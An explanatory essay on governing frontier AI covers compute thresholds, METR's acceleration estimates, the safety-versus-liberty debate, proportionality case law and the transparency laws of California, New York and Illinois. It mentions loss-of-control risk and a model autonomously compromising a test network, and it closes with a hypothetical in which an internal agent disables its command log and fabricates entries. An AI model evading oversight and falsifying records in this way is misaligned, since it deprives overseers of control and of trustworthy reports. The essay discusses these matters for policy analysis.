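# Governing Fast-Moving Frontier AI: Regulation, Public Safety and Civil Liberties

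## Why is fast AI progress hard to regulate?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. A model at the frontier in 2023 is an ordinary one today. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted only five to ten companies building frontier models in the United States, and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments can make these companies publish their safety tests, require outside testing, block a model or switch it off, check who is using it, or limit the pace of development. Models change faster than governments usually write rules, which makes all of these tools harder to use.

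To train a model, a company runs an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network repeatedly predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The total amount of arithmetic in a training run is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers have used compute as a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model is.

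Most proposals single out only a few dangers. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, named four: help with making biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot stop), and automated AI research. Anthropic includes automated research, which does not kill anyone directly, because it could bring the other three sooner or make them worse. How much harm counts as catastrophic depends on how a law is written. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, covered mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

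### Two clocks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most direct case that speed itself is the problem. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act on anything, so a law written for one generation of models will take effect on a very different one. Amodei judges that even the policies now under way lag at least a year behind the technology. But he also writes that slowness often protects against the hasty use of governments' grave powers, so he does not simply want legislatures to hurry.

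Anthropic's own record illustrates this difficulty. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought the risks were too unclear for binding rules, and it later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that fail. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic sells related models and benefits if people think they are powerful, which doesn't make the claim false but is a reason to check it against independent measurements.

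### Hayek and Collingridge

Amodei connects the argument to two older problems that are not specific to AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people who do the work, and that no central authority can collect it in time to use it well. Applied to regulation, his argument implies that officials often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules burden companies without making anyone safer.

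Most frontier AI research happens inside the laboratories, so outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of its pace, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A legislature can order the handful of companies that hold this knowledge to hand it over. The harder problem is that the companies care what the regulator concludes. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) repeats Anthropic's stated reason, which was to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may well be the real reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's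 judgement for much of the result.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different dilemma in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, society can still steer it but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. AI developers are at this early stage with their own next models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how strong results in mathematics began to arrive once a model passed a certain score on a general measure of prediction, though it was not clear beforehand that they would. Pachocki expects further new abilities at the next range of scores, does not know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A legislator listing dangerous abilities for 2027 would need to know which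 abilities will emerge, and even the developer does not know that.

Even experts get such lists wrong. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, Amodei reports that a rigid list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance effort to items that matter little while omitting some of the largest risks. Legislatures can rewrite statutes much less easily than a company can rewrite its own policy.

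Hayek's problem is a reason for regulators to wait until somebody has the information, while Collingridge's is a reason not to wait until the technology is too entrenched to control. A legislature can partly resolve this conflict by writing slow-changing requirements, such as duties to test and report, into the statute and letting an agency adjust the rest. Anthropic recommends that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. The drawback of giving officials the discretion to change rules quickly is that they can do so for bad reasons.

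### How fast are the models improving?

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest look any outsider has published. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one scale. Anthropic's models have risen on that scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

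The figure depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this last gap could arise because the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or of 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, also with much uncertainty,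 and it gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees rated themselves up to twelve times as fast with the newest model.

OpenAI's published data measure something narrower, the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token in a text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

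The sevenfold figure probably overstates the change in what the models can do. The score hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time through later stages of training that the score largely misses. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI gives a similar account, crediting the 2026 drop mostly to long-running research and investment in compute and only in smaller part to automation. Two broader indexes of ability also stayed on trend. In a note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026),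 METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how much use they make of additional output tokens.

Hacking is the ability behind much of the political alarm. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pooled about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Those benchmarks mostly test exploit development, which means building a working attack on a known flaw. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily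 audited code library, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had trouble keeping its forecasts current. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI put the doubling time of AI's cyber ability at eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace. It was still unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

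Amodei's argument depends less on acceleration than the attention to it suggests. Even if the sceptics are right that progress has not sped up at all since 2024, the old pace was enough to take models from 30-second programming tasks to tasks of several hours while a typical bill made its way through committee. Acceleration shortens the time available to legislate, but legislation was already slower than AI progress.

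### Why a benchmark is a poor measure of harm

A fast-rising benchmark score does not necessarily mean that danger is rising equally fast, because benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can grade. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most benchmarks use self-contained, well-defined tasks, while real work involves other people, shifting goals and disputes over whether the job was done well. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a standard automated test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI to argue that the real tasks models can complete are far shorter than popular forecasts imply. Naam also argues that the length of these tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October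 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

Even with a capable model, someone has to want to cause harm, get past the developer's safeguards and find a weak enough target. In AISI's best-known test, an attacker takes over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that the network had no active defenders or security tools, and that attackers faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI could not tell from these results whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

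The error can also run in the other direction. In the same simulation, the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. That is a moderate improvement on a chart, but for the network's owner it means facing an intruder who sometimes takes everything instead of one who always stalls. Harm can therefore stay flat while scores climb, then jump after a small further gain, which makes it especially hard to regulate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the flat stage. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

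### How a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers nevertheless need a line somewhere, and the commonest choice has been training compute, because a company can work it out before training begins. The standard estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the network makes its prediction, and about four when the training program works out the correction. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold for Anthropic's proposed duties but below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26.

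If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold every year, then two years later a developer could match this model with 1.8 × 10^25 ÷ 9 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Anthropic's threshold and a fiftieth of California's. The new model would have the same ability and any danger that comes with it, but no duty would apply. The compute needed would fall below 10^25 FLOP after little more than six months. This would take about ten months if the compute needed fell twofold every year, and about three months if it fell tenfold.

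The threefold figure is an assumption. Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, but gives no rate. Evidence from late 2026 suggests the problem is getting worse, but does not show by how much. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a FLOP count would not have registered the cause. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. OpenAI's case is more mixed, because the company partly credits its 2026 gains to larger investments in compute, which a threshold would catch.

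Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem, in which a fixed compute threshold covers too many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that the most common complaint about SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was that more and more models would cross it as the price of compute fell, until the bill covered companies far from the frontier. The bill's sponsors responded by adding a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. A single fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones in the same year.

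Training compute also doesn't account for capability gains made after training. Developers link several models together with other software, and they let a model work longer on a hard problem. In AISI's network simulation, performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Two companies could run the same model, with the same training FLOP, and end up with systems that differ greatly in their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

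### Models, companies and who gets caught

Instead of compute, regulators can use revenue, spending or measured ability to decide which developers to cover. Anthropic's definition of a "covered developer", meaning a company to which the rules apply, uses all of these except ability. The company must train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Four hypothetical developers show where the triggers give different results.

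| Invented developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above $500 million AI revenue | Above $1 billion AI research | Dangerous ability | Anthropic's combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group training a small model | No | No | No | No | Not covered |
| Start-up matching a two-year-old frontier model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes, if the older model had it | Not covered |
| Rich laboratory with a large model and nothing on sale yet | Yes | No | Yes | Unknown until tested | Covered |
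| Software firm selling services built on other companies' models | No | Yes | No | Only what it buys in | Not covered |

Revenue is easy to audit, but it tracks commercial success and arrives late, since a laboratory can have a dangerous model long before it has customers. Spending can be measured earlier, because developers spend the money before the model exists. Lawmakers actually care about ability, and in theory a threshold based on it would stay relevant longest, but it would also be the hardest to administer. A developer learns whether the law applies only after building the model and paying for the tests, and the tests are imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could say with confidence whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 20 hours.

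Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should regulate AI companies instead of trying to pick out models. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A firm would come under the rules through a trigger such as its total yearly spending on AI research. The rules would then cover its conduct as a whole, including matters not tied to a particular model, such as how it guards its research secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules for models and uses but give them a smaller role. They argue that rules for uses can hinder innovation as much as rules for models, because compliance costs put customers off adopting the technology.

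METR's later findings strengthen this argument from 2025. Much of Anthropic's measured acceleration came from internal models that it had not released. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would have missed them, but a rule that applies to the company itself would have covered them from the start.

The weakness of an entity-based law is that it does not cover the start-up in the second row of the table, however dangerous the start-up's model is. If the compute needed for such a model keeps falling, there will be more of these firms every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan are writing about the frontier, where new risks should appear first, and for that purpose the gap is tolerable for a while, but not indefinitely.

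A high spending floor protects small developers and academic researchers better than the other options. No developer would spend $1 billion on research without knowing it, and a university group can tell that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer or running a test. A capability threshold alone would be the worst option for them, because every developer would have to run tests to prove it was exempt. If governments also want to catch dangerous models that are cheap to build, they can keep the spending floor for legal duties and pay for tests of smaller developers' models. The public, which benefits from knowing whether those models are dangerous, would then pay to find out.

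The threshold a rule sets also determines whose liberties it affects. Rules on which models people may publish, or what those models may answer, can limit free speech because they give the government control over a means of expression and learning. Privacy is at risk because a company can keep dangerous users out only by finding out who its users are and, often, what they ask. Due process requires that a developer or user facing an official order receive notice, reasons and a hearing, and a developer cannot contest a threshold it cannot read, such as the classified one the federal government now uses. Equal treatment is at risk because officials with enough discretion to keep pace with the technology could also use it to spare a favoured company, punish a critic or exclude people because of their nationality.

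## In what sense do safety and liberty trade off?

People often describe liberty and safety as a balance, in which the public gives up some freedom for some safety. Lawyers and philosophers debated that view at length after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the disputes were over surveillance, detention and interrogation. Much of that debate applies to AI, where officials again want discretion to act against a danger that the public cannot easily verify.

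### The security-liberty frontier

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule gave the picture its most rigorous form in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). On a chart of every possible policy, with security on one axis and liberty on the other, the outermost policies form a frontier. A government whose policy lies inside the frontier can improve both security and liberty, but once it reaches the frontier, gaining more of one means losing some of the other. Posner and Vermeule call this the tradeoff thesis. They add a deference thesis, which holds that the executive is better placed than judges or legislators to respond in an emergency, so courts and Congress should defer to it more than usual.

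The thesis that safety and liberty trade off is hard to deny, partly because it claims so little. In a passage quoted by Blackman (2011), in *Ben Franklin and Robert Jackson on Liberty, Security, and Social Cost*, Posner and Vermeule grant that security and liberty can be "complements as well as substitutes". Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, answers critics that the thesis isn't refuted by policies inside the frontier, where one good can still be increased without reducing the other. He is right, but this means the thesis alone can't establish whether a particular rule requires a sacrifice. Someone must first show that policy has reached the frontier, and it probably hasn't in the case of AI, because the rules are so new.

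Some AI rules would improve both safety and liberty. If a government publishes its criteria for blocking a model, developers can build to them before release, and a developer whose model is blocked can argue that officials misapplied them. Legal protection for whistleblowers lets employees speak more freely and gives regulators facts that a company might have withheld. Both rules can be abused. An employee can leak a trade secret under cover of a safety report, and a developer can train a model to pass a published test. But a government can publish the standard and still keep the most sensitive test questions secret.

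Other rules would reduce both safety and liberty. A secret threshold is unfair to developers and less safe than a published one, because they cannot deliberately stay within a limit they don't know. A ban on publishing jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, would restrict researchers' speech and probably leave the weaknesses unrepaired for longer. Identity checks, however, do involve a trade-off, because even well-designed ones take some privacy from lawful users.

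### Should courts defer?

The deference thesis needs a much stronger assumption. According to Davies's review of *Terror in the Balance*, which has the same title as the book, Posner and Vermeule assume that the executive chooses policies on the security-liberty frontier. They also assume that its mistakes are random, so it is right on average. On these assumptions, a decision to restrict liberty is no more likely to be wrong than a decision to build a highway, and there is no reason to expect judges to improve on it.

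There is good reason to think that people weighing safety against liberty tend to overstate the danger. *Who Holds the Balance?* (Sagar 2009) summarises Cass Sunstein's view that people overrate dangers they can easily picture and focus on the worst case without asking how likely it is. Posner and Vermeule reject the idea that judges can correct for panic. Sagar's own objection concerns secrecy, and would hold even if everyone stayed calm. In his example, the government of a fictional country, Peacestan, imposes a curfew because it expects a neighbour to invade. When citizens ask for the evidence, officials reply that releasing it would help the enemy. The same officials decide whether that is true, so if they have exaggerated the threat, they control the information that would expose them.

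A government that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons has a similar reason for secrecy, and often a good one. As a modest remedy, Davies proposes that judges check whether the executive has a reasonable explanation for its actions, as they would with any other agency. Judges can do that without knowing more about AI than the officials do.

Posner and Vermeule also face the objection that an emergency might go on forever, and they accept that it might. In *Online Symposium* (2007) they write that the emergency, in the broad sense, "never ends" because technology has made the public more vulnerable, and that this justifies a lasting shift of power to the executive. To prevent abuse they rely on elections, political competition and limited public scrutiny. This answer is uncomfortable for AI because, if models keep improving, each new one is a reason to give the executive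 more power, and there is no obvious date for returning any of it unless the emergency law sets one.

### Whose liberty, and whose safety?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wrote the best-known criticism of the scales metaphor, a 2003 essay called "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance". Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, sets out its main points. A new restriction seldom falls on everyone equally, and may in effect trade "the liberties of the few against the security of the majority". Its supporters must show that it would make people substantially safer, because wanting to be seen doing something does not justify it. Since less liberty usually means more power for the state, the public should also expect officials to use some of that power for other purposes.

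Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, develops the point about distribution. Someone who wears a seat belt gives up a little freedom and is safer as a result. Airport screening is similar, since every passenger queues and benefits. But when an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because another passenger saw them praying, one group loses liberty and another gains whatever security there is. Anti-terrorist measures may also make the people who lose liberty less safe. In July 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician.

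This objection holds even if Posner and Vermeule are right that governments err at random, because officials could impose the right amount of restriction on average and still restrict the same people every time.

In AI policy, an identity check on every user burdens everyone, like the airport queue, while a ban on users of one nationality burdens a few, like the removal of the praying passengers. A block on one company's model also burdens a few people to protect everyone, but Waldron accepts that politics produces losers all the time, as when a new highway ruins the restaurants on the old road. The serious cases are those in which the losers give up something previously regarded as a right. Most of a developer's lost revenue is an ordinary loss like the restaurants', but the loss of a fair hearing is serious because a hearing has been regarded as a right.

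Waldron complains in *Safety and Security* that people define liberty with some care but almost never say what they mean by security. An official who restricts a model for the sake of security might mean fewer deaths, fewer hacked companies or a longer national lead over a rival, and a measure that achieves one of these may do nothing for the others.

### Rights as limits

On a third view, some rights should not be weighed against safety at all. Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over the general welfare, and Robert Nozick described them as side-constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. Nozick argued that one person can accept a loss now for a gain later, but society is made up of separate people, each with only one life, so a gain to others does not compensate the person who bears the loss. Waldron writes that, on this view, a commitment to rights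 means being willing to forgo some safety.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend many of its guarantees in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but they may never suspend a few of them, such as the ban on torture. Even permitted suspensions may not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Nationality is not on that list, which matters for rules that restrict access to an AI model by nationality.

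Meisels rejects the image of a balance between safety and liberty, arguing that personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty because people must be alive to have any liberties. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes this possibility seriously. But according to Sagar's summary, Richard Tuck argues that once people rank rights, the right to life comes first and can override all the others. Tuck concludes that civil liberties may be safer with a utilitarian who treats security as one interest among several.

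The reply is strong when the danger is mass death. But it doesn't follow that every small reduction in the risk of death outranks every other right, or governments would have to ban private cars. Waldron himself accepts that a very great increase in danger can justify rethinking some rights, though not the absolute ones. Most AI rules affect speech, privacy, property and fair procedure, which governments may usually limit if their reasons are strong enough. So the dispute is about how strong the reasons must be and who judges them.

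### The proportionality test

Courts in Britain and much of Europe require a measure that interferes with a fundamental right to pass every step of a four-step test. They ask whether the aim is important enough to justify the interference (legitimate aim), whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it (necessity), and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests (balance in the strict sense). Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) gives the steps as Britain's highest court now states them. American courts use other tests, which vary with the right at stake, though in some speech cases they too look for a weighty aim and a less restrictive alternative.

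A government that blocks an AI model because of its hacking ability, to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, plainly has a legitimate aim. Suitability can also be easy to show, judging by the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Ministers had frozen the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, as part of the sanctions against Russia. The court upheld the freeze by four to one, holding that ministers needed to show only that it plausibly contributed to the combined effect of all the sanctions.

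An older case more closely resembles a block on a single model. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court struck the order down by five to four, because comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out one. The Treasury had used milder measures against the comparable banks, and Lord Sumption reasoned, in a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles*, that if those were sufficient, the harsher order was irrational. A developer whose model was blocked while similar models stayed on sale could make the same argument, and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models raised such a dispute over comparable abilities.

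The bank also won on procedure, by six to three, because the Treasury had given it no notice. A warning would not have defeated the order's purpose, since the bank could have rearranged its affairs as easily after the order as before it. That reasoning would not protect every AI developer. A developer warned of a block on an open-weight model could publish its parameters for anyone to download before the order took effect, and nobody could recall them.

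The last step is the most contested. In *Shvidler* the majority gave ministers wide latitude because of their responsibility for foreign affairs and their greater expertise. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, objected to the phrase "fair balance" because it implies a common unit for measuring benefits to society against wrongs to an individual. He also thought that judges who defer to the executive on this step abdicate their responsibility. Public Law for Everyone doubts that the majority was so crude, since it made its own assessment and only gave weight to the ministers' views. The legal scholar Möller goes further and argues that Dworkin's theory of rights, properly understood, supports proportionality. Even so, Leggatt was right to resist deference at this step. Ministers may well know more than judges about whether a sanction, or a block on a model, will work, but that expertise does not settle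 how much one person may fairly be made to lose for it.

### A worked example

The simplest way to weigh a block is to compare its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

expected harm avoided = chance of harm × size of harm × share of the risk removed

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage over the next year, and blocking it would cost its developer and customers $300 million over the same period. If the block removes the whole risk, it prevents 1% × $50 billion = $500 million of expected harm, which is $200 million more than it costs. If other models could cause the same damage and leave half the risk in place, the block prevents $250 million of expected harm, which is $50 million less than it costs. It breaks even when it removes 60% of the risk. The blocked model is the same in both cases, so officials who tested only that model could not tell whether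 to block it.

The calculation leaves out rights unless somebody puts a price on them. The $300 million might include a research group's lost income, but not the wrong of silencing it or of denying the developer a hearing. The total is also the same whoever bears the cost. Suppose officials instead bar only foreign users, which costs $60 million and removes 20% of the risk. This measure passes because it prevents $100 million of expected harm, $40 million more than it costs, while the block on everyone fails even though it removes half the risk. By this calculation alone, officials should bar only foreign users, which puts the whole burden on people with no vote.

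The 1% is also much less certain than it looks, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. If one credible expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, a fully effective block prevents between $50 million and $2.5 billion of expected harm, and its $300 million cost falls well inside that range. Averaging the two estimates would produce a single answer without adding any information about the risk.

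A government can lift a block but cannot reverse deaths, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act before the estimates improve. A certain loss of $500 million is also not equivalent to a small chance of a disaster from which a country never recovers. The same reasoning favours measures that officials can undo. Suppose a one-year block is equally likely to remove all the risk or only half of it, with risk and cost spread evenly over the year. If officials keep the block for the full year, its average net benefit is $75 million. If they learn after a month how much risk it removes, and lift it if the answer is half, the average rises to about $98 million. The review is therefore worth about $23 million, provided that officials do lift the block in that case.

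### Four questions for any tool

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any proposed rule. Does it reduce the risk, given what people can still do with other models? Could a milder measure reduce it as much? Who bears the burden, and do they share in the benefit? If officials are wrong, can someone correct the error in time?

A rule that does not reduce the risk fails, whatever the answers to the other questions. Officials usually hold the evidence on whether a rule does, so they should have to produce it, if necessary to a judge in a closed hearing. When they cannot be confident that a rule will work, they have more reason to insist that it be mild and easy to reverse. A regulator that wrongly clears a model must also be able to act once the model is in use. Laws that require developers to publish their safety practices restrict users very little, and a legislature can amend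 them if they turn out badly, but it is harder to tell whether they reduce the risk.

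## What do transparency laws require, and are they enough?

Transparency laws require a developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, follow what it has published, and report serious incidents to the state. California enacted the first such American law for frontier models in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and Connecticut has a narrower one.

### What the statutes require

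California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning but not the operations a model performs while working on a problem. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which are those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

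SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. The definition surprisingly excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however large the damage.

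Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The statute does not set the danger thresholds or require the company to hire outside assessors. A company may change its framework at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can go in the system card. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

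Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

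New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The changes brought the act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they added the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for a repeat offence. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* gives as 72 hours after a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred.

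New York will also have a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In *New York Joins California*, Davis Polk expects the office to share enforcement with the attorney general. The act, as published by the New York State Senate, has a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to adjust some details without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

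Illinois went further than California and New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Neither of the other states has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to publish a framework also begins then, while the whistleblower rules start in January 2027. The bill passed by the legislature also included a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

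| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they publish | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework |
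| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; notice to law enforcement if imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle severe risks; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own | Protection and confidential channels |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
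| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |

The Illinois audit checks only whether a company has met its own safety commitments, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. The company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement with a poor history in corporate accounting.

### One incident, from discovery to the public record

Suppose engineers at a large California developer discover that an AI agent used inside the company has been switching off the log of its own commands and replacing it with false entries. Nobody has been hurt. SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident only if the model used deception to subvert the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company decides whether the incident meets those conditions, and if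 it concludes that the agent was merely taking a shortcut, it does not have to report the incident to the state.

If the company decides the incident qualifies, it has until March 16 to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. On the form, the company must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short plain description, and state whether the model was being used internally. In New York, it would have about three days to report.

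The Office must review the report. The Office or the attorney general may pass it to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or another state agency, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. SB 53 gives the Office no power to inspect the agent or order the company to stop using it. The public cannot obtain the report, because the statute exempts it from California's Public Records Act. At the start of 2028, the Office will send the legislature and governor an annual summary that includes the incident only in anonymised and aggregated form.

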